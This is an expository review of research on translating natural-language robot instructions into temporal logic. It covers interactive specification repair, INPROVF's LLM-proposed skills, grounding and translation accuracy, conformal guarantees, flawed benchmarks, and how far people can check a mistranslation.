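In 2015, Lignos and colleagues left the automatic suggestion of assumptions to future work. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (Boteanu, Arkin and colleagues, 2017), which Kress-Gazit co-authored, describes a system that suggests assumptions by asking the user questions. If an instruction produces an unrealizable specification, the system first adds what the robot currently perceives, such as a blue cube on the table and an open bin. If the specification is still unrealizable, the system computes a counterstrategy and derives an assumption that would block it, using a simplified version of Alur, Moarref and Topcu's method. It then asks the user a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the blue block remain within reach?" If the user says yes, the system adds the assumption and tries synthesis again. This continues until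 it has a controller or the user has rejected every suggestion.

The user can approve assumptions without reading logic, but the question does not mean quite the same thing as the formula. The assumption behind the blue-block question is $\Box\Diamond\mathit{observed\_cube\_blue}$, which means that the robot observes a blue cube infinitely often, though the cube may disappear in between. A user who expects to borrow the cube now and then might truthfully answer no, and the system would reject a true assumption.

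Boteanu and colleagues tested the part of the system that interprets instructions, using 60 written instructions for sorting and stacking cubes. The model fully recovered the meaning of 42 when they trained it on both tasks together. When they trained it on each task separately, it recovered 19 of 21 stacking instructions and 28 of 39 sorting instructions. They trained and tested on the same instructions, so these figures do not measure how well it handles new ones. They also ran the dialogue on a two-armed Baxter robot, but reported no study of whether users understood the questions or answered them correctly.

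*Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots* (Rosser, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that asked the user questions to fill gaps in a robot's map. The map for the simulated robot, Astrobee, included three modules of the International Space Station but not the connections between them. When synthesis failed, the system added one possible connection at a time to a copy of the map and tested whether a controller then existed. If so, it asked the user whether the connection was real.

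Rosser and colleagues demonstrated three scenarios, with a language model trained on just 15 sentences. In one, the robot was in the Kibo module and the user had told it only that Kibo connects to Harmony. When told to go to Columbus, the robot asked whether Kibo connects to Columbus, and the user said no. It then asked whether Harmony connects to Columbus. The user said yes, and the robot set off through Harmony. The first question took about seven seconds to produce and the second took three. These questions are easier to answer reliably than Boteanu and colleagues' because they concern the present layout of the station rather than what will happen to a block later. But the system could supply only one missing fact at a time. If the user had not mentioned the connection between Kibo and Harmony, no single true fact would have given the robot a route.

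*OntoPlan* (2026), a system for planning robot tasks, gives some evidence that users' answers help. On ten ambiguous instructions, it reached the goal in eight cases when users answered its questions, but in only one when it received a fixed automatic reply. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, though the difference is large.

### Repairs proposed by a language model

Asking questions beforehand does not help if an assumption turns out to be false while the robot is working. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which Kress-Gazit also co-authored, addresses this problem with a system that gives the robot new skills. In its main example, a robot carries a full cup towards an area where empty cups are forbidden. The specification assumes that a cup can change between full and empty only while it is on a table, but this one becomes empty in the robot's hand. The robot needs a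 new skill that takes it back the way it came, so it can put the cup down and wait for a refill.

INPROVF uses a large language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, to propose such skills. The model first translates the formal description of the workspace and the existing controller into English. Given these descriptions, the task and the broken assumption, it then writes new skills in a fixed format that lists the conditions before, during and after each one. A conventional program checks the format, adds the skills to the specification and relaxes the broken assumption to allow what happened. A GR(1) synthesizer then tests whether a controller exists. If none does, the program analyzes the counterstrategy and sends the model an English description of which safety requirement a skill breaks or which goal still cannot be reached. It finds broken safety requirements with the same kind of one-step check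 that explains illegal moves in the 2015 game. The model has up to five rounds to produce skills that work.

Meng and colleagues tested INPROVF on 12 broken assumptions in four simulated workspaces, with three runs for each:

| Version | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Full system | 97.22% (35 of 36) |
| Without feedback from the formal analysis | 72.22% |
| Without the translation into English | 55.56% |

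They also compared INPROVF with their earlier repair method, which used only formal techniques. In the smallest workspace, the average times were similar, at 92 seconds for INPROVF and 144 for the older method. In the three larger workspaces, the older method never finished within the 3,000-second limit. They let one of those runs continue for more than five hours, until the computer ran out of memory. They acknowledge that the comparison may be unfair, because the language model runs on highly optimized hardware and software and their older program does not.

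A bad suggestion from the language model wastes time, but the synthesizer rejects it if the resulting specification is unrealizable. INPROVF extends the guarantee to cover the event that broke the old one, unlike a repair that adds an assumption. The check still depends on the model's description of each new skill. If the robot cannot physically make the movement described, the repair may fail even if the specification is realizable.

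## How far can the step from English to logic be trusted?

Lignos and colleagues tested how well SLURP interpreted English from 14 people who did not know which words or sentences the system could process. Each participant played a first-person video game that simulated a search-and-rescue mission, in which they rescued hostages and stopped hostage takers from escaping. They typed commands to a robot called Junior, which searched rooms and defused bombs. The mission failed if the participant entered a room with a live bomb or let too many hostage takers escape, so nobody could finish without the robot.

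Participants practised on four easier scenarios with smaller maps before the final one, which had fourteen rooms joined by hallways in a ring. The experimenter told them to talk to the robot, Junior, as they would to a person who needs instructions, and to include articles and prepositions. During training they could ask about the rules and the controls, but the experimenter never suggested what to say to Junior.

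All 14 participants completed every scenario. They gave 628 commands in total, of which Lignos and colleagues excluded 69. Of the remaining 559, they counted 526 (94.1%) as understood, meaning that the system synthesized a controller and ran it. They examined the other 33 by hand:

| Cause of the error | Commands | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 10 | In "Rescue the hostages", the tagger labelled "rescue" as a noun. |
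| Verb not understood | 9 | SLURP had no link from "walk" to the robot's movement. |
| Shorthand | 7 | The user typed only "defuse" or "bedroom". |
| Other | 4 | In "If you see a bomb, defuse it", SLURP could not interpret "it". |
| Semantic parsing | 2 | In "Turn around", SLURP did not recognize "around" as an argument. |
| Syntactic parsing | 1 | In "Go to north rooms, then go to east rooms", the parser did not restore a missing subject. |

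Most of these errors arose because the tagger and parser were trained mainly on newspaper text, which contains very few commands. Some of the verb errors were easier to fix, since "destroy" and "walk" needed only a link to the existing actions for defusing and going.

The error messages helped people recover. A participant who told the robot to walk got the reply "Sorry, but I don't know how to walk", and found that "go" or "move" worked. For the command "If there is a bomb, defuse it", the error message identified "it" as the word the system couldn't interpret. Lignos and colleagues point out that a system with a formal grammar would have reported only that it could not parse the sentence.

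### What the 94.1% measures

A program labelled each command as understood or not based on the system's own response. If SLURP had misread a command and built a controller for the wrong task, the command would have counted as understood. This was probably rare in this game, because "Go to the lab" and "Defuse the bomb" are hard to misread and a player would notice a robot in the wrong room. But the study did not compare the formulas with what the participants meant.

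The exclusions also affect the figure. Lignos and colleagues left out typing errors, jokes such as ordering the robot to dance, remarks such as "good job", commands the robot could not carry out in the scenario, needless repetitions of commands it had already failed to understand, and commands lost to faults in the game software. They don't say how many commands they excluded for each reason. Some of the exclusions are reasonable, but real users also make typing errors and repeat failed commands. If every excluded command counted as a failure, the rate would be 526 out of 628, or 83.8%, which is a lower limit rather than a fairer estimate.

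The 94.1% figure also covers both the training scenarios and the final one. A participant who learned in training that "walk" fails could say "go" from then on, so the figure mixes first attempts with wording learned through practice.

Participants needed the robot only to move between rooms and defuse bombs. They did not have to ban rooms, set up patrols or order deliveries, where errors in a formula can be harder to see. Lignos and colleagues also had no comparison group using structured English or a menu, so the study can't show that free English works better than either. It does show that untrained people can find wording that SLURP accepts for simple commands, quickly enough to finish a mission under time pressure.

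### Limits that the authors name

Lignos and colleagues suggest collecting a large set of robot commands for training to reduce tagging errors, including those with phrases such as "turn on". Complex actions would still need hand-written formulas, and negation would remain an open problem.

Another limit is that the paper's examples use a single specification that stays the same throughout the mission. LTLMoP can synthesize a new controller and switch to it while the robot is running, but the paper leaves open how the system and the user should communicate about such changes. Suppose a user says "Avoid the kitchen" in the morning and "Go to the kitchen" in the afternoon. The user may mean to cancel the first command or may have forgotten it. A system that adds the new formulas to the old ones will report a conflict, and one that replaces the old ones may drop a restriction that still matters.

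### Language models as translators

Large language models avoid many of the 2015 system's errors because they don't depend on a tagger trained on newspapers or a fixed list of verbs. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a navigation system called Lang2LTL. It finds the phrases that refer to places, matches each one to an entry in a map database, and replaces them with letters before translating the sentence into logic. For example, "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank" becomes "Go to A, but only after visiting B".

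Lang2LTL produced the right formula for 81.83% of commands in 21 cities it had not been trained on. This is lower than SLURP's 94.1%, but the measure is stricter because Liu and colleagues compared each formula with a correct one. Lang2LTL did not handle pronouns either. If a city had two identical landmarks, such as two Starbucks branches, Lang2LTL picked one at random, whereas SLURP's designers would have wanted an error message.

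Language models also sometimes leave out a parenthesis or an operand. *LTLCodeGen* (Rabiei, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by having the model write a short Python program from ready-made functions such as `ltl_and` and `ltl_eventually`. Running the program produces a formula with correct syntax, but its meaning can still differ from the instruction's.

### Words that the robot does not know

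One way for a well-formed formula to fail is in grounding, the link between the user's words and the robot's own symbols. English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, give the example "The robot must find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping." Many translators turn this into

$$\Diamond(\mathit{prop}_1 \wedge \Diamond\,\mathit{prop}_2)$$

which has the right structure but doesn't specify what the two propositions are. The robot in the example has actions called *search* and *deliver*, an object called *backpack* and a place called *loading_dock*. A planner cannot use the formula until something connects "bookbag" to *backpack* and "shipping" to *loading_dock*.

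GinSign, their system, makes this connection in two steps. A small language model first chooses an action from the robot's list. The list also specifies what type of thing each action applies to, so the model then has to choose only among objects or places of that type. English and colleagues tested it on three simulated settings and scored each translation twice, once for its logical structure alone and once with the grounding included:

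| System and measure | Traffic lights | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL, structure only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lang2LTL, with grounding | 73.6% | 59.0% | 38.8% |
| GinSign, structure only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GinSign, with grounding | 98.3% | 93.4% | 95.0% |

The warehouse was hardest for Lang2LTL because the words used for an item there are often quite different from its name in the system. GinSign's average with grounding is 95.5%. All three settings come from one benchmark, and GinSign did worse on settings left out of its training. It also assumes that the robot's list of symbols stays fixed during use.

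A grounding error is dangerous in the same way as SLURP's silent misreadings. If a translator links "bookbag" to the wrong object, synthesis may still succeed, and the robot will deliver that object while provably meeting its specification.

### A guarantee for the translation itself

Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConformalNL2LTL*, offer a guarantee about the translation, though a statistical one. The user chooses a success rate $1-\alpha$, such as 95%, and the method ensures that

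$$P(\varphi \equiv \xi) \geq 1-\alpha$$

where $\varphi$ is the formula, $\xi$ is the instruction and $\equiv$ means that exactly the same robot plans satisfy both.

The system builds the formula one symbol at a time. At each step it asks a language model ten times for the next operator or proposition, and treats the share of times an answer appears as the model's confidence in it. Language models are often confident and wrong, so the system needs to know how much confidence is enough. It finds out from a set of instructions with known translations, using a technique called conformal prediction. For each known instruction $i$, it computes the score

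$$r_i = 1 - \min F$$

where $\min F$ is the lowest confidence that the correct answer received at any step. A high score means that the correct answer was nearly lost somewhere along the way.

With 200 known instructions and a target of 95%, the system takes the 191st score in ascending order as its limit. If that score is 0.7, the system keeps every answer with a confidence of at least 0.3, meaning that the answer appears at least three times out of ten. If the new instruction comes from the same source as the known ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among all 201. The chance that its score is within the limit is therefore at least 191/201, or just over 95%, and in that case the system keeps the correct answer at every step.

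If only one answer remains, the system uses it. If several remain, it asks a second language model the same question and keeps the answers that remain for both models. If there is still more than one, it asks the user to choose.

The guarantee has two main conditions. New instructions must come from the same distribution as the known ones, and the user must choose the right answer whenever it is among the options. Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated the system on delivery and transport tasks, then tested it on more of these and on unfamiliar tasks such as relaying messages, greeting people and exploring:

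| Target | Success on familiar tasks | Familiar tasks needing user help | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks needing user help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On familiar tasks, the results are close to the targets and better than the 87.4% the system achieved in a separate test when it took the most frequent answer. On unfamiliar tasks, the guarantee no longer applies, and the system cannot reliably detect this. With a 95% target, it failed on about a fifth of the unfamiliar tasks but asked for help on only 3.5% of them.

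Even when its conditions are met, the translation guarantee is weaker than the controller's, which covers every run that satisfies the assumptions. The translation guarantee holds only on average over many instructions, so a user who has just typed a command doesn't know whether it is one of the 5% that may fail.

How far the translation can be trusted also depends on whose interpretation counts as correct. One test instruction is to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the delivery can happen at any time, or only after the robot reaches street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues treated the first reading as correct, but acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold for a user who interprets such sentences differently from the person who supplied the known translations.

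### Doubts about the benchmarks

The accuracy scores are also based on the assumption that each test sentence has one correct formula. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, examined four common benchmarks and found that this is not always true. In one, 76 of the 100 test examples also appeared in the training data. Other examples had wrong formulas, or formulas that were always true or always false.

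Ambiguity was more common. Read strictly, an instruction to go first to A, then to B and stay there forbids the robot from entering B before it has been to A. The benchmark's formula allows the robot to enter B first. A system trained on the benchmark can learn to use this looser reading, which improves its score without making it better at understanding users. Saha and colleagues removed 60 examples from two of the benchmarks, almost a third of the total, because the strict and loose readings gave different formulas.

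They also compared a benchmark whose entries average nine words with sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273. Four language models produced formulas with the same meaning for 86.7% of the benchmark entries but only 25% of the laws. Their system, NeuroSTAR, uses such disagreements. It converts the competing formulas into automata, finds sequences of events that one formula allows and another forbids, and has language models check these sequences against the original text. Of 106 laws that they reviewed, 89 received a formula that met a necessary condition for being correct, though a formula can meet this condition and still be wrong.

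### From English to a verified circuit

*Natural Synthesis* (2026) tests the whole route from English to a verified result, but for hardware circuits rather than robots. Its dataset pairs 57 difficult circuit descriptions in English with formal specifications written by people. In one set of runs, the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro translated each description into a formal specification and then designed a circuit from that specification. In another, it designed the circuit directly from the English. A conventional verification program then checked the circuits.

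The two routes from English produced an average of 30.0 and 31.7 circuits that provably satisfied the human-written specification. The same method produced 38.3 when it started from that specification instead, about seven or eight more.

The translations themselves did less well. On average, 9.3 of the 57 were provably equivalent to the human version and 8.7 were provably different. Another 12.7 still had syntax errors after three attempts, and the remaining 26.3 were too complex for the checking program to decide within 30 minutes. A formula that differs from the human version can still be correct, because some of the English descriptions allow more than one reading.

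The most relevant result for the 2015 system comes from the circuits designed through a translation. On average, 33.7 of them satisfied the model's own specification, but only 25.7 also satisfied the human-written one. So about eight circuits per run were provably correct by the model's specification but not shown to meet the human-written one.

### Translators that choose from a list

*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent translator, designed to run on the robot's own hardware without a network connection. It uses a small model that can only answer multiple-choice questions, such as whether the instruction includes a place to avoid and, if so, which one. A fixed program then assembles the answers into a formula, much as SLURP fills in its macros. On a set of instructions for a mining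 robot, the translator made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate language model the researchers trained for comparison, and used about a tenth of the time and energy.

This design guarantees that every formula is well-formed and lets an engineer determine in advance which formulas the translator can produce. A second version, which builds the formula one level at a time, can also handle nested requirements. For both versions, Schön and colleagues state that accuracy "can only be estimated", because it depends on the trained model and on what users ask for. The translator never asks the user for clarification, so it must choose one reading of an ambiguous instruction.

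### Can a person catch a mistranslation?

Even if no program can guarantee that a particular sentence is translated correctly, a person can check the translation before the robot starts. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot planner, based on temporal logic, whose user inspects the translation and a map of the places it refers to. The planner's correctness is relative to the translated specification, its grounding and the modelled actions.

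The mistakes can be small. Sundarsingh and colleagues report that misplaced parentheses caused most of their language models' errors. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the correct formula is

$$\Diamond(\mathit{monument\_3} \wedge \mathit{photo} \wedge \Box\,\mathit{monument\_3})$$

but the model wrote

$$\Diamond(\mathit{monument\_3} \wedge \mathit{photo}) \wedge \Box\,\mathit{monument\_3}$$

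The second formula requires the robot to be at the monument from the start. If the robot starts somewhere else, synthesis fails and reveals the mistake. If it starts at the monument, the two formulas lead to the same behavior as long as it takes its picture. Synthesis detects this error only when the error makes the task impossible, and it misses the many errors that leave the task possible.

A checker also has to know exactly what the propositions mean. In the same system, *crate_8* is true when the robot is near crate 8, and *p_crate_8* is true when it picks the crate up. So $\Box\neg\mathit{crate\_8}$ would be a wrong translation of "Never pick up crate 8", because it bans the robot from going near the crate. Someone who knows temporal logic but not these naming rules could easily approve this formula. The faulty benchmark formulas that Saha and colleagues found are further evidence that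 errors can remain in data that specialists use.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) pairs each formula with an explanation written by a language model, for people who can't read formulas, and suggests also showing the formula on a timeline. This second translation, from logic back to English, can also be wrong. A model that has seen the original instruction might repeat what the user asked for instead of describing what the formula requires. SLURP's generation tree avoids this problem because fixed rules produce both the formula and its description, though the descriptions are vague about timing.

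Example behaviors may be easier to judge. NeuroSTAR already generates sequences of events that satisfy one formula but not another, though it gives them to language models rather than users. A user could answer the same kind of question, such as "May the robot enter B before it has been to A?", without reading any logic. This would catch a misunderstanding only if at least one candidate formula avoids it.

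### Kress-Gazit on formal methods and learning

Kress-Gazit returned to the relation between formal methods and machine learning in a March 2025 talk at Princeton, *Formal methods for robotics in the age of big data* (Kress-Gazit, 2025). In the abstract, she asks what role formal methods "can, and should" play now that robot learning and data-driven models have advanced so far. She presents the two approaches as complementary, and says she will discuss the promise and challenges of formal methods and the "synergies" she sees with data-driven methods.

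In INPROVF, the repair system she co-authored in the same year, a synthesizer checks the skills that a language model proposes. This is harder to do for translation. The synthesizer can reject a bad skill because it already has a specification to check against, but a translator has to produce the specification from a sentence, and only the user knows what they meant by it.
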